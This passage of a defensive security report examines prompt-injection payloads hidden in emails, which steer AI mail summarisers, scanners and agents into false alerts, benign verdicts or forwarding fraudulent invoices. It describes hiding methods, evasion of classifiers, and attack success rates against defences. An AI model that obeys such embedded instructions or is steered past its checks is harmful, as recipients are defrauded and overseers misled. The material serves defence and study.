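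Nobody has tested how often people reason this way. The reasoning also applies only to hidden payloads. If the attacker left the text visible at the bottom of a long email, a reader who scrolled far enough would find an instruction addressed to the assistant, with no obvious innocent explanation. Whether the text is hidden or visible, the account's own security page is a better place to check, because the email's author can't add anything to it.

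## Have criminals used planted alerts?

No public report seems to document a criminal email that put a false alert with a phone number into someone's AI summary, or a victim who called such a number. Criminals do hide text in emails, and some of it contains instructions for AI systems. The closest published example is an invoice email with instructions to add a false item about a supplier's payment details to the summary. Accounts of it mention no phone number.

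News stories often merge several claims: that criminals hide text to confuse spam filters, that they write payloads for AI assistants, that some of these payloads are meant to produce a false alert, and that people have fallen for one. There is plenty of evidence that criminals hide text, but very little for the other claims.

Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. On its product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, the email security company Sublime Security defines indirect prompt injection as hidden text meant to make a security system let a malicious email through. It calls an email's instructions to an assistant "direct" injection, although most researchers would call them indirect. A reader who sees a Sublime figure for indirect injections could easily mistake it for a count of attacks on assistants.

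### Hidden text for spam filters

The largest numbers are for text salting, in which a phisher hides harmless text in an email to mislead the filter. In July 2026 the email security company Barracuda said it had found more than a million phishing emails that used it. According to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026), some senders put invisible text inside phrases such as "Your password expired" so that scanners looking for the exact wording would miss them. Others added stories or project notes to outweigh words like "urgent". The visible text told people to claim loyalty points or gift cards before they expired.

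The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists this as an incident because the emails got past AI-based filters. Nothing in either account suggests that the hidden text contained instructions for a summary feature. A summary of a salted email might mention the project notes, but that would be a side effect that didn't help the phisher.

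Bertiger and Wescott, researchers at Sublime, published samples of such text in May 2026. A fake cloud storage renewal contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter in size-zero type. A health insurance lure contained a passage from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The researchers call both indirect prompt injection, though neither passage contains instructions for a model. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in a single week, but had not seen the trick work.

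Microsoft came across the same kind of evasion while looking for payloads. Its researchers searched for invisible Unicode tag characters, but the first version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After they excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing or forwarding messages.

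Then, on 9 February 2026, daily matches jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. Microsoft (2026) traced almost all of them to one phishing campaign offering business loans. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million matching messages in a day and used the technique heavily until mid-May. The researchers found no instructions to an assistant in the sample they examined. The sender had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" to keep filters from recognising them.

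This is better evidence about payloads than Barracuda's million, because Microsoft searched a very large volume of mail for them. But the search covered only one method of hiding, so it would have missed an email like the one in the Gemini demonstration, which used styling to hide ordinary letters.

### Orders to security scanners

Some criminal emails contain instructions for language models, but mostly for models that check whether an email is dangerous. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from 6 September 2025 with a supposed Booking.com invoice. Its hidden text included irrelevant comments in several languages and an instruction for the "LLM" to classify the message as benign.

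Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in real mail tries to get the email classified as benign. Their published example is a phishing email that asks the recipient to review a shared document. Below a long blank space, small grey text imitates data about the user's open browser tabs, then says in the first person that the writer ignores any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the aim was to make an AI scanner mistake this text for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. That would resemble the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues found so effective.

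The text could also be there by accident, if someone wrote the email with a browser's AI assistant and pasted in part of the assistant's own prompt. Scholten and Filar don't discuss this, though they allow that the fake tab data might have another purpose, such as identifying the phishing kit. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* reports on hidden prompts in another phishing email. The person who found them was also unsure what they were for and said they might be "obfuscation noise or even a false flag".

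A payload for a scanner is meant to make the model report that nothing is wrong, which is the opposite of a planted alert. The recipient never sees the model's output. These emails still show that criminals know how to put instructions in hidden text, which is most of the technical skill a planted alert requires.

### Orders to assistants

In July 2025, the month of the Gemini disclosure, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* reported that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails, written to manipulate AI assistants. It illustrates the danger with a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, in which the assistant read an old email while answering an unrelated question and then leaked internal data. The article shows that Barracuda believed such attacks were under way, but it gives no sample, count or victim that an outsider could check.

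Barracuda gave more detail on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message with the same address in the "From" and "To" fields, which made it look like internal mail. It came from a public-sector domain and had a good spam score. Its attachment was password-protected, so security software often couldn't open it, but the email gave the recipient the password. Hidden instructions could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent.

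The payload would therefore bring the recipient back to an email they had ignored, and the harm would still come from the attachment. Mascellino notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. The published accounts also don't name an assistant that followed the instructions or a person who opened the file because of a summary.

Two weeks later, on 22 October, Sublime saw a campaign that combined invoice fraud with a payload for AI agents (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The emails went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 from someone posing as a cybersecurity company. They included a made-up exchange with the recipient's chief executive or co-founder, and a 10% discount that was about to expire.

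The sender hid the payload in two ways, writing it in Unicode tag characters and putting those inside a white element with no height or width. The payload was an instruction for the agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the target's own company. If the agent complied, the invoice might enter the normal payment process as though the controller had forwarded it.

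An agent that can send mail could carry out that order, but a summary feature can't. Sublime tried the payload on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some flagged the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent's account doesn't mention any agent that forwarded a real invoice or any company that paid one.

This campaign is the best-documented case of criminals planting instructions for a mailbox assistant, and those instructions did not include showing an alert. That makes sense for a fraudster who already has a convincing invoice, because the quickest way to get paid is to get the invoice processed. A planted alert would suit a fraudster who already runs a call centre.

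### The invoice with a false priority action

Barracuda's October research also includes the closest example to a planted alert. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a false priority action about changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed it might send the next payment to the attacker.

The false action would appear in the summary as the assistant's own advice, just as a planted alert would. An attacker could adapt the payload for callback phishing by replacing the payment details with a security warning and a phone number, but a security warning would fit an invoice less well than a change of payment details.

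It isn't certain that a criminal ever sent this email. Mascellino calls it a real-world example, and Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* says researchers observed it, but neither gives a date, a target or the number of messages. Barracuda's other examples include a CV containing a request for a perfect score, a request for a support bot to reveal its configuration, and web documentation that plants malicious code through a coding assistant. These targets are mostly unrelated, so the examples may come from a general collection of payloads rather than a single campaign.

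Someone searching for criminal use would find several articles that repeat this example, all published within a week and based on the same research by Barracuda. Arntz (2026) retold it on 12 October in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, written for the antivirus company Malwarebytes, and *Dynamic Business* retold it the same day.

### How common are payloads?

In May, five months before Sublime reported the invoice campaign, Bertiger and Wescott wrote that Sublime seldom sees prompt injection "in headline form (less than 1%)", meaning attempts to make an AI do something outside its normal bounds. They don't say what the percentage is of. If they mean 1% of the injections Sublime detects, the total includes emails padded with newsletters and romance novels, and planted alerts could be at most a small part of that 1%. They also describe attacks on AI agents that manage mailboxes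 as mostly proof of concept.

Addison (2026), who works for the security company Darktrace, reports in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* that the company began monitoring for signs of prompt injection in late 2025. By May 2026, the number of its customers' systems showing such signs had risen by 90%. The article doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could have been from 10 to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Darktrace looks for unusual concentrations of prompt-like language and gives extra weight to hidden text, but Addison acknowledges that it can't always say for certain what a match is.

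Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the software security non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that criminals are experimenting with indirect prompt injection and that underground communities discuss and sell tools for it. But he had not seen evidence that it was a "routine, large-scale email attack technique yet".

Khodayari and colleagues searched half of a large public archive of web pages from October 2025 and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million. The pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators planted about 81% of the instructions themselves, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments and posts. Many were defensive. Across all their sources, the researchers counted roughly 4,000 instructions meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 meant to identify AI bots, and 1,500 meant to manipulate somebody's reputation.

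None of the ten most common templates contains an instruction to show a security warning. The closest contains an instruction for the AI to send the user to a particular website instead, and all 359 pages with that template were on one host.

These rates are a poor guide to email. A website's operator may want to keep AI systems away, but an email's sender has no similar reason to write instructions for the recipient's assistant, so a larger share of email payloads is probably hostile. The researchers also found candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. A payload worded as a polite request for a security notice at the end of a summary might contain none of these phrases, so an email filter that relies on familiar wording could miss it too.

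### Victims and missing evidence

Google said in July 2025 that it had seen no use of the Gemini technique, and no later report appears to name anyone who lost money to a planted alert. Addison writes that prompt injection of all kinds, including data theft, has only a handful of documented victims so far, but doesn't identify them. The article's two main examples are ShadowLeak, which used an email to make ChatGPT disclose personal information, and HashJack, which hides instructions in the last part of a web address. HashJack can make a browser's assistant give false contact details, which is similar to planting a phone number but doesn't involve email.

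Some people could have fallen for planted alerts without anyone knowing. Somebody who loses money over the phone reports a phone scam, and may remember only that "Google" told them to call. The original summary may be gone by then, since a mail program can write a new one each time, and an updated model may leave out the alert. An investigator would have to get the email's code and think to look for hidden text.

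A small campaign would also be hard to notice in the statistics, because a dozen victims would not stand out among the tens of thousands of support-scam complaints the FBI receives each year.

Payloads are easier to find than victims because they stay in the email whether or not the attack works, and security companies scan a great many emails. The lack of a published payload with a phone number is therefore stronger evidence against widespread use than the lack of known victims. Criminals may still have sent a few targeted emails, or used visible payloads that a scanner classed as ordinary phishing. Security companies also usually can't see the summary the recipient read. Google and Microsoft supply both the mailbox and the assistant, so they could more easily match a payload with the summary it produced, if they keep the necessary records.

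Almost all these reports come from companies that sell email security, including Barracuda, Sublime, Darktrace and Microsoft. They have a commercial reason to present a new threat as growing, which may explain why their posts so often give a percentage without a total or an example without a date. A real email that made Gemini or Copilot display a scammer's phone number would be excellent publicity for the first company to catch it. That makes it more informative that none of them seems to have published one in the 17 months after the Gemini disclosure.

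## What stops a planted alert, and what gets past?

A planted alert can fail at several points. A mail filter can stop the email, or the summary feature's software can delete the payload before the model reads it. The model can ignore the payload, a check on the finished summary can catch the alert, and the reader can decide not to call.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes deterministic defences, which make a particular attack impossible whatever the model does, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. For example, if a chat program never loads images from unknown addresses, a tricked model can't leak data through such images. Most of the deterministic defences that Google and Microsoft have published cover images, links, access to files and actions such as sending mail. A planted alert with a phone number needs none of these, so the defences against it are mostly probabilistic.

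Microsoft's policy treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability if it has a security impact, such as data theft or an unintended action, and considers much of the influence of outside text on a model harmless. A false sentence in a summary is a borderline case under that policy, although Microsoft published the Copilot alerts as a vulnerability in March 2026.

### Before delivery

Microsoft Defender for Office 365, which filters email for organisations, gained a prompt-injection detector in July 2026. According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), a guide for administrators, the detector decodes disguised passages, then examines the whole message, including the HTML styling, off-screen text and quoted replies. Defender combines a language model's verdict with its usual signals about the email. If it finds an injection, it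 classifies the message as "High Confidence Phish" and quarantines it, so neither the recipient nor the assistant can read it.

Microsoft's notice to administrators, *MC1422060* (2026), announced a preview of the detector from early July and a general release in early September, which Microsoft later moved to early October. On 26 November, Touil's *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (2026) reported that Defender had caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks and was quarantining them. The detector is clearly in use, but this doesn't prove that the general release kept to its date, because the preview already quarantined such emails.

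Whether it catches planted alerts is less clear. The notice says the target is content that tries to manipulate AI assistants, which would include a planted alert. But the purposes Microsoft lists are stealing data, discovering which tools an assistant can use and exposing its system prompt. The O365Reports guide adds misleading summaries as a risk, such as when a hidden order tells the assistant to report an invoice as paid, but Microsoft has not promised to detect such payloads.

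A detector trained to recognise orders addressed to an assistant would probably catch the 2025 Gemini payload whatever the order was for, but it might miss a polite request to end the summary with a security notice. Microsoft's count doesn't show whether this happens, because it covers only what Defender caught and isn't broken down by purpose. The count is about 350 emails a day, far fewer than the millions a day sent earlier in the year by a phishing campaign that used invisible characters. Payloads may be that rare, or Defender may be missing many of them.

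Some mailboxes don't have the detector. It comes with Defender's Plan 2 and Microsoft's E5 licence, where it is on by default. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can also read any shared mailbox its user has access to, such as one for customer enquiries. It recommends licensing every shared mailbox that receives outside email. The detector also checks only inbound email, as Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* explains, so it doesn't catch payloads in files, Teams messages or web pages.

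### Keeping the payload from the model

If the email is delivered, the summary feature's software can still sanitise it when extracting the text, by working out what the recipient would see and giving the model only that. Gibney recommends this because nearly half of the text the model received in the Forcepoint test was the hidden payload. With only the visible text, the model would have read practically the same email as in the clean runs. Gibney didn't test this, but a model can't copy a phone number it never received, so the outcome hardly depends on the model.

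Good sanitisation almost guarantees protection against hidden payloads, but it is difficult to decide what counts as hidden. Figueroa suggests that companies strip or neutralise styles that make text white, transparent or size zero. If the software removes only the style, the payload becomes ordinary black text. The recipient can see it, which may expose the attack, but the model still reads it. The software has to delete the words as well to protect the summary.

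Deleting all white text would remove legitimate content, because companies often put white words on coloured buttons and banners. Many newsletters also contain a hidden line that supplies the inbox preview, so a quarantine rule for any white or zero-width text, which Figueroa also proposes, would hold back a lot of legitimate mail. A more accurate sanitiser would lay out the email as a mail program does and compare each word's colour with its background. It would still have to decide how to treat pale grey type, or text that is visible on a phone but hidden on a desktop. An attacker can try to use text that the software counts as visible but few people would notice.

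The sanitiser is designed to check only whether the recipient could see the text, so it lets visible payloads through. An instruction in black type at the foot of a long thread is visible to anyone who scrolls that far, and so is a forged message like those in Forcepoint's September test. Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can contain an injection. Sanitisation still makes the attack riskier for the sender, because a recipient who checks the email can find the payload.

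Neither Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) nor Gavish's April 2026 update lists removing hidden text as one of Gemini's defences. Google may do this without having announced it. The defences it has published mostly deal with instructions after the software has extracted them.

A blunter control, described in Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), lets administrators exclude all external email from Copilot, which then can't summarise it or use it in answers. This stops an outsider's payload, whether hidden or visible, and forged threads too. According to Office 365 IT Pros, the control also covers emails already in the mailbox and works without Plan 2.

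The control is off by default, and many organisations will probably leave it off, because long emails from customers and suppliers are among the emails people most want summarised. It wouldn't stop a payload sent from a colleague's hijacked account, and might not stop one in an outside email that a colleague had forwarded. The preview began in June 2026, and Microsoft has since postponed the general release by six months, to late January 2027.

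### Telling the model what not to obey

Once the payload is in the prompt, the model has to recognise it as part of the email. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique makes the email's text look different from the instructions. The software can put random markers before and after the email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The operator's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

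Markers at the start and end of an email are the easiest to add, but their effect on the model may fade if the email is long. Putting a character between every word marks the email throughout, and encoding sets it apart even more clearly, though a weak model may then have trouble reading it at all. Microsoft classes all three methods as probabilistic. Ye and colleagues did not test Spotlighting, but their experiments give a reason for caution, because the style of a passage influenced the models they examined more than its role label did.

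Google similarly surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any other instructions. Figueroa proposes a more specific reminder, which tells the model to ignore anything styled to be invisible. The model can follow this reminder only if its input includes the styling.

Specific reminders may also have a downside. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email agents deciding whether to open links, with ten sets of operator's instructions. The emails were ordinary phishing without payloads. One model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. Instructions to look for one sign, a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's, worked well until the attacker registered a matching domain. Some models that had done well with general instructions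 caught up to 19 percentage points less phishing with narrow ones. A reminder about invisible text might make a model less wary of visible payloads, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Google also uses classifiers, separate models trained to spot malicious instructions in emails and files. If a classifier finds such instructions in one of several emails, Gemini leaves out that email's harmful content and summarises the rest. If all the emails are affected, Gemini gives no answer. Google was still rolling out these classifiers in June 2025, which may be one reason the Gemini demonstration worked a month later.

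Gavish's 2026 update is mostly about maintaining the same layers, including revising the instructions for the language models that act as checks. The deterministic defences in the update are user confirmation, removal of unsafe links, and rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another. None of them applies to a sentence containing a phone number. The emergency pattern rules could block a known scam number, but scammers often change numbers within days.

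Google sells a related detector, Model Armor, to companies that build their own AI applications. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for 9 October 2026 announce more accurate detection and fewer false alarms for Workspace emails and documents, but give no rates. The notes also record increases in the amount of text the filter can examine, from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026. A long thread could easily exceed 2,000 tokens, so the higher limit gives an attacker much less chance of placing a payload in text the filter doesn't examine.

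### Attackers who adapt

Google has published no success rates for these layers. The best public figures on comparable defences come from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a contest to attack a simulated email assistant. In most scenarios, a user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about a project, and one of the emails came from a contestant. The contestant won if that email made the assistant send a particular word to a particular address without any defence detecting it. Contestants knew which defences were in place and could try as often as they liked.

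The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received about 371,000 submissions, of which fewer than 1% succeeded. That rate counts every failed draft, so the share of teams that eventually got through is a better guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The table gives that share for the most demanding scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The average number of failed attempts covers all the scenarios but includes only the teams that succeeded.

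| Defence, winter 2024–25 | Teams that got through | Failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal state | 44% | 159 |
| Second language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

Even 506 attempts would not deter a criminal who can test payloads automatically on their own account. Combining the defences helped most. The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase in March and April 2025, and no team beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

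The classifier did badly because many winning emails read like normal office mail. One was a chatty note from a colleague who was in trouble with the boss and needed a confirmation sent quickly. When the researchers ran the detectors on every main-phase email that had triggered the assistant's mail tool, the classifier recognised 60 to 68% of them and the judge 99.4%. A judge costs more because a language model has to read every email, and Gmail handles an enormous number of them.

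Wording that steers a model strongly is easier to detect. About 19% of the submissions that a defence flagged had made the assistant call the mail tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. An attacker who wants an alert copied exactly faces the same trade-off, since a blunt order is more likely to be followed but also more likely to be caught.

Planting an alert is in some ways easier than what the contestants had to do. The assistant only has to include a sentence in its answer, not use a tool. Criminals can also test the attack on their own account and read the summary, while the contestants never saw the assistant's output. But GPT-4o-mini was hardest to fool when it summarised just two emails. If that holds for commercial assistants, the summary button on a single message may be harder to attack than a summary of the whole inbox.

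Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They also succeeded 32% of the time on a Meta model trained specifically to resist injection, compared with less than 5% on older tests built from fixed templates. A company's low failure rate on such a template test is therefore weak evidence that its model will resist attackers who write their own emails.

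The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contestants' techniques. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Newer models seem harder to fool, but nobody revised these 500 attacks after seeing them fail, as the contestants did and a criminal would.

### Checking the finished summary

Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage. For an assistant that can send mail, that means restricting its actions. With a summary feature, the harm comes from the text the user reads, so the equivalent is an output filter that checks the summary before the user sees it. Figueroa proposes scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or suppressing any that contain them.

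Such a filter works regardless of how the payload reached the model, so it can catch visible payloads and forged threads as well as hidden text. But legitimate emails also contain phone numbers, and their summaries repeat them. As an invented example, suppose a company's staff read 100,000 summaries in a month, and ten contain a planted alert with a phone number.

| Rule | Honest summaries flagged | Planted alerts caught | Planted alerts among flagged summaries |
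|---|---|---|---|
| Any phone number, web address or urgent security language | 12%, or 11,999 | 10 | 1 in about 1,200 |
| A phone number together with urgent security language | 0.2%, or 200 | 9 | 1 in 23 |
| A phone number that is absent from the visible email | 0.05%, or 50 | 8 | 1 in 7 |

Under the broad rule, staff would see a warning on about one summary in eight, nearly always for a dial-in number or a delivery contact, and would soon ignore the warnings. Suppressing those summaries would be worse, since the number is often what the reader wanted. Requiring both signs removes most of the false alarms, but a bank's genuine fraud notice would still trigger the rule, and an attacker could avoid it with a calm sentence about a routine account review.

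The narrowest rule blocks any phone number in the summary that doesn't also appear in the text the recipient can see. The software compares only the digits and doesn't need to judge tone. This is a simple version of Gibney's advice to cross-check a model's output against its source. False alarms would come from numbers written in two formats, or from numbers in an image that the model could read but the checking software could not. The rule would also usefully catch numbers the model had miscopied.

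The same comparison, applied to amounts of money, would have flagged all ten injected summaries in Forcepoint's August test, because the false figure did not appear in the visible email. It would have flagged none in the September version, which had a forged message in plain view.

The rule fails in the same way whenever the attacker's number is visible. A scammer could put the number in an ordinary-looking signature and hide only the warning that directs readers to it. The number would then match the visible email, although the warning would not. Software that searches only for digits might also miss a number spelled out in words, and an alert with instructions to reply or visit a website contains no number to check.

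The check also overlaps a good deal with sanitisation. Both depend on deciding what the reader can see, so a mistake about pale grey type could defeat both if they share the same code. When sanitisation works, a hidden number never reaches the model, and the check adds little. The check is most useful as a separate backstop, and for companies that can't change how an assistant they bought extracts its text but can inspect the summaries.

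If a summary contains a web address that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as unsafe, Gemini replaces the address with the words "suspicious link removed". Google doesn't mention an equivalent for phone numbers in its account. Building one would be harder, because Google would need a reliable list of scam numbers, and companies are slow to share such numbers.

### Labels, sources and removal notices

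Mail providers could also make their own account warnings easier to distinguish from a summary's text. A provider can display these warnings in a fixed place that the model's text can never reach, and tell users that a summary will never contain one. A planted alert would then appear in the wrong place. This guarantees only where real warnings appear, and it helps only readers who know the convention. Many might not learn it, since Cau and colleagues noted that people often overlook the banners above their emails.

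Figueroa suggests separating the assistant's own text from quoted material and adding a "Why was this line added?" link that shows the passage behind each line. In the Gemini demonstration, that link would have exposed the hidden instruction. Outlook's numbered citations also identify sources, but they link to an email rather than a passage, so a recipient who follows one to an email with a hidden payload will see nothing wrong.

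If the model writes its own citations, a payload can instruct it to write a false one. It is safer to have software match each line of the summary against the visible email and mark any line that has no match. Because summaries paraphrase, the matching would be imprecise for most sentences, but phone numbers are easy to match. If the thread itself is forged, the citation would accurately point to the forged message. In that case, the summary can at best attribute the claim to the email so that it doesn't sound like the provider's own warning.

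The last kind of label tells users that the product removed something. Google can show a yellow banner with a link to a help page when a defence blocks a summary. A notice is just as useful when Gemini leaves out only the malicious part, because without one the reader sees a harmless-looking summary of a hostile email and has no reason to distrust the sender.

These banners also get people used to seeing security messages next to summaries, which is where a planted alert appears. Attackers would find it harder to exploit a banner's format if real banners only explained what the product removed and never asked the reader to phone anyone or sign in.

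Gemini asks the user to confirm riskier actions, such as deleting calendar events. It can't do this before a reader calls the attacker, because the reader makes the call on their own phone.

### Training and practical advice

Figueroa recommends teaching staff that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts, but anti-phishing training in general has a discouraging record. Litvak cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis (2025), in which neither lectures nor interactive lessons significantly reduced clicks on phishing links. The p-value was 0.450, meaning that if training had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least as large about 45% of the time. All the effect sizes were negligible (below 0.01). With so many participants, any benefit large enough to matter should have been detectable.

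*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier study in a large organisation, concluded that many employees will eventually fall for phishing if they are continuously exposed to it. Training that only makes employees less likely to fall for each email would therefore leave a company vulnerable to an attacker who keeps sending them.

Both studies concern phishing emails, where the trainee has to judge each message. A rule never to call a phone number in a summary about account security would be simpler, because readers wouldn't have to tell real alerts from false ones. They would lose almost nothing by following it even when the warning is genuine, since the account's own page will show the same problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would remember the rule when alarmed.

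Someone who sees such a warning should open the account's security page by typing its address or using the provider's app. At work, they can call the helpdesk on the number in the staff directory. Rereading the email may reveal the planted text, but finding nothing doesn't prove the warning is real, because the text may be hidden. They should report the email as phishing and keep it, since its code is the best evidence of what happened. Anyone who has already called should hang up and change the password through the account's own page. If the caller persuaded them to install remote-access software, they should disconnect the computer from the internet and use a different device to tell their IT department.
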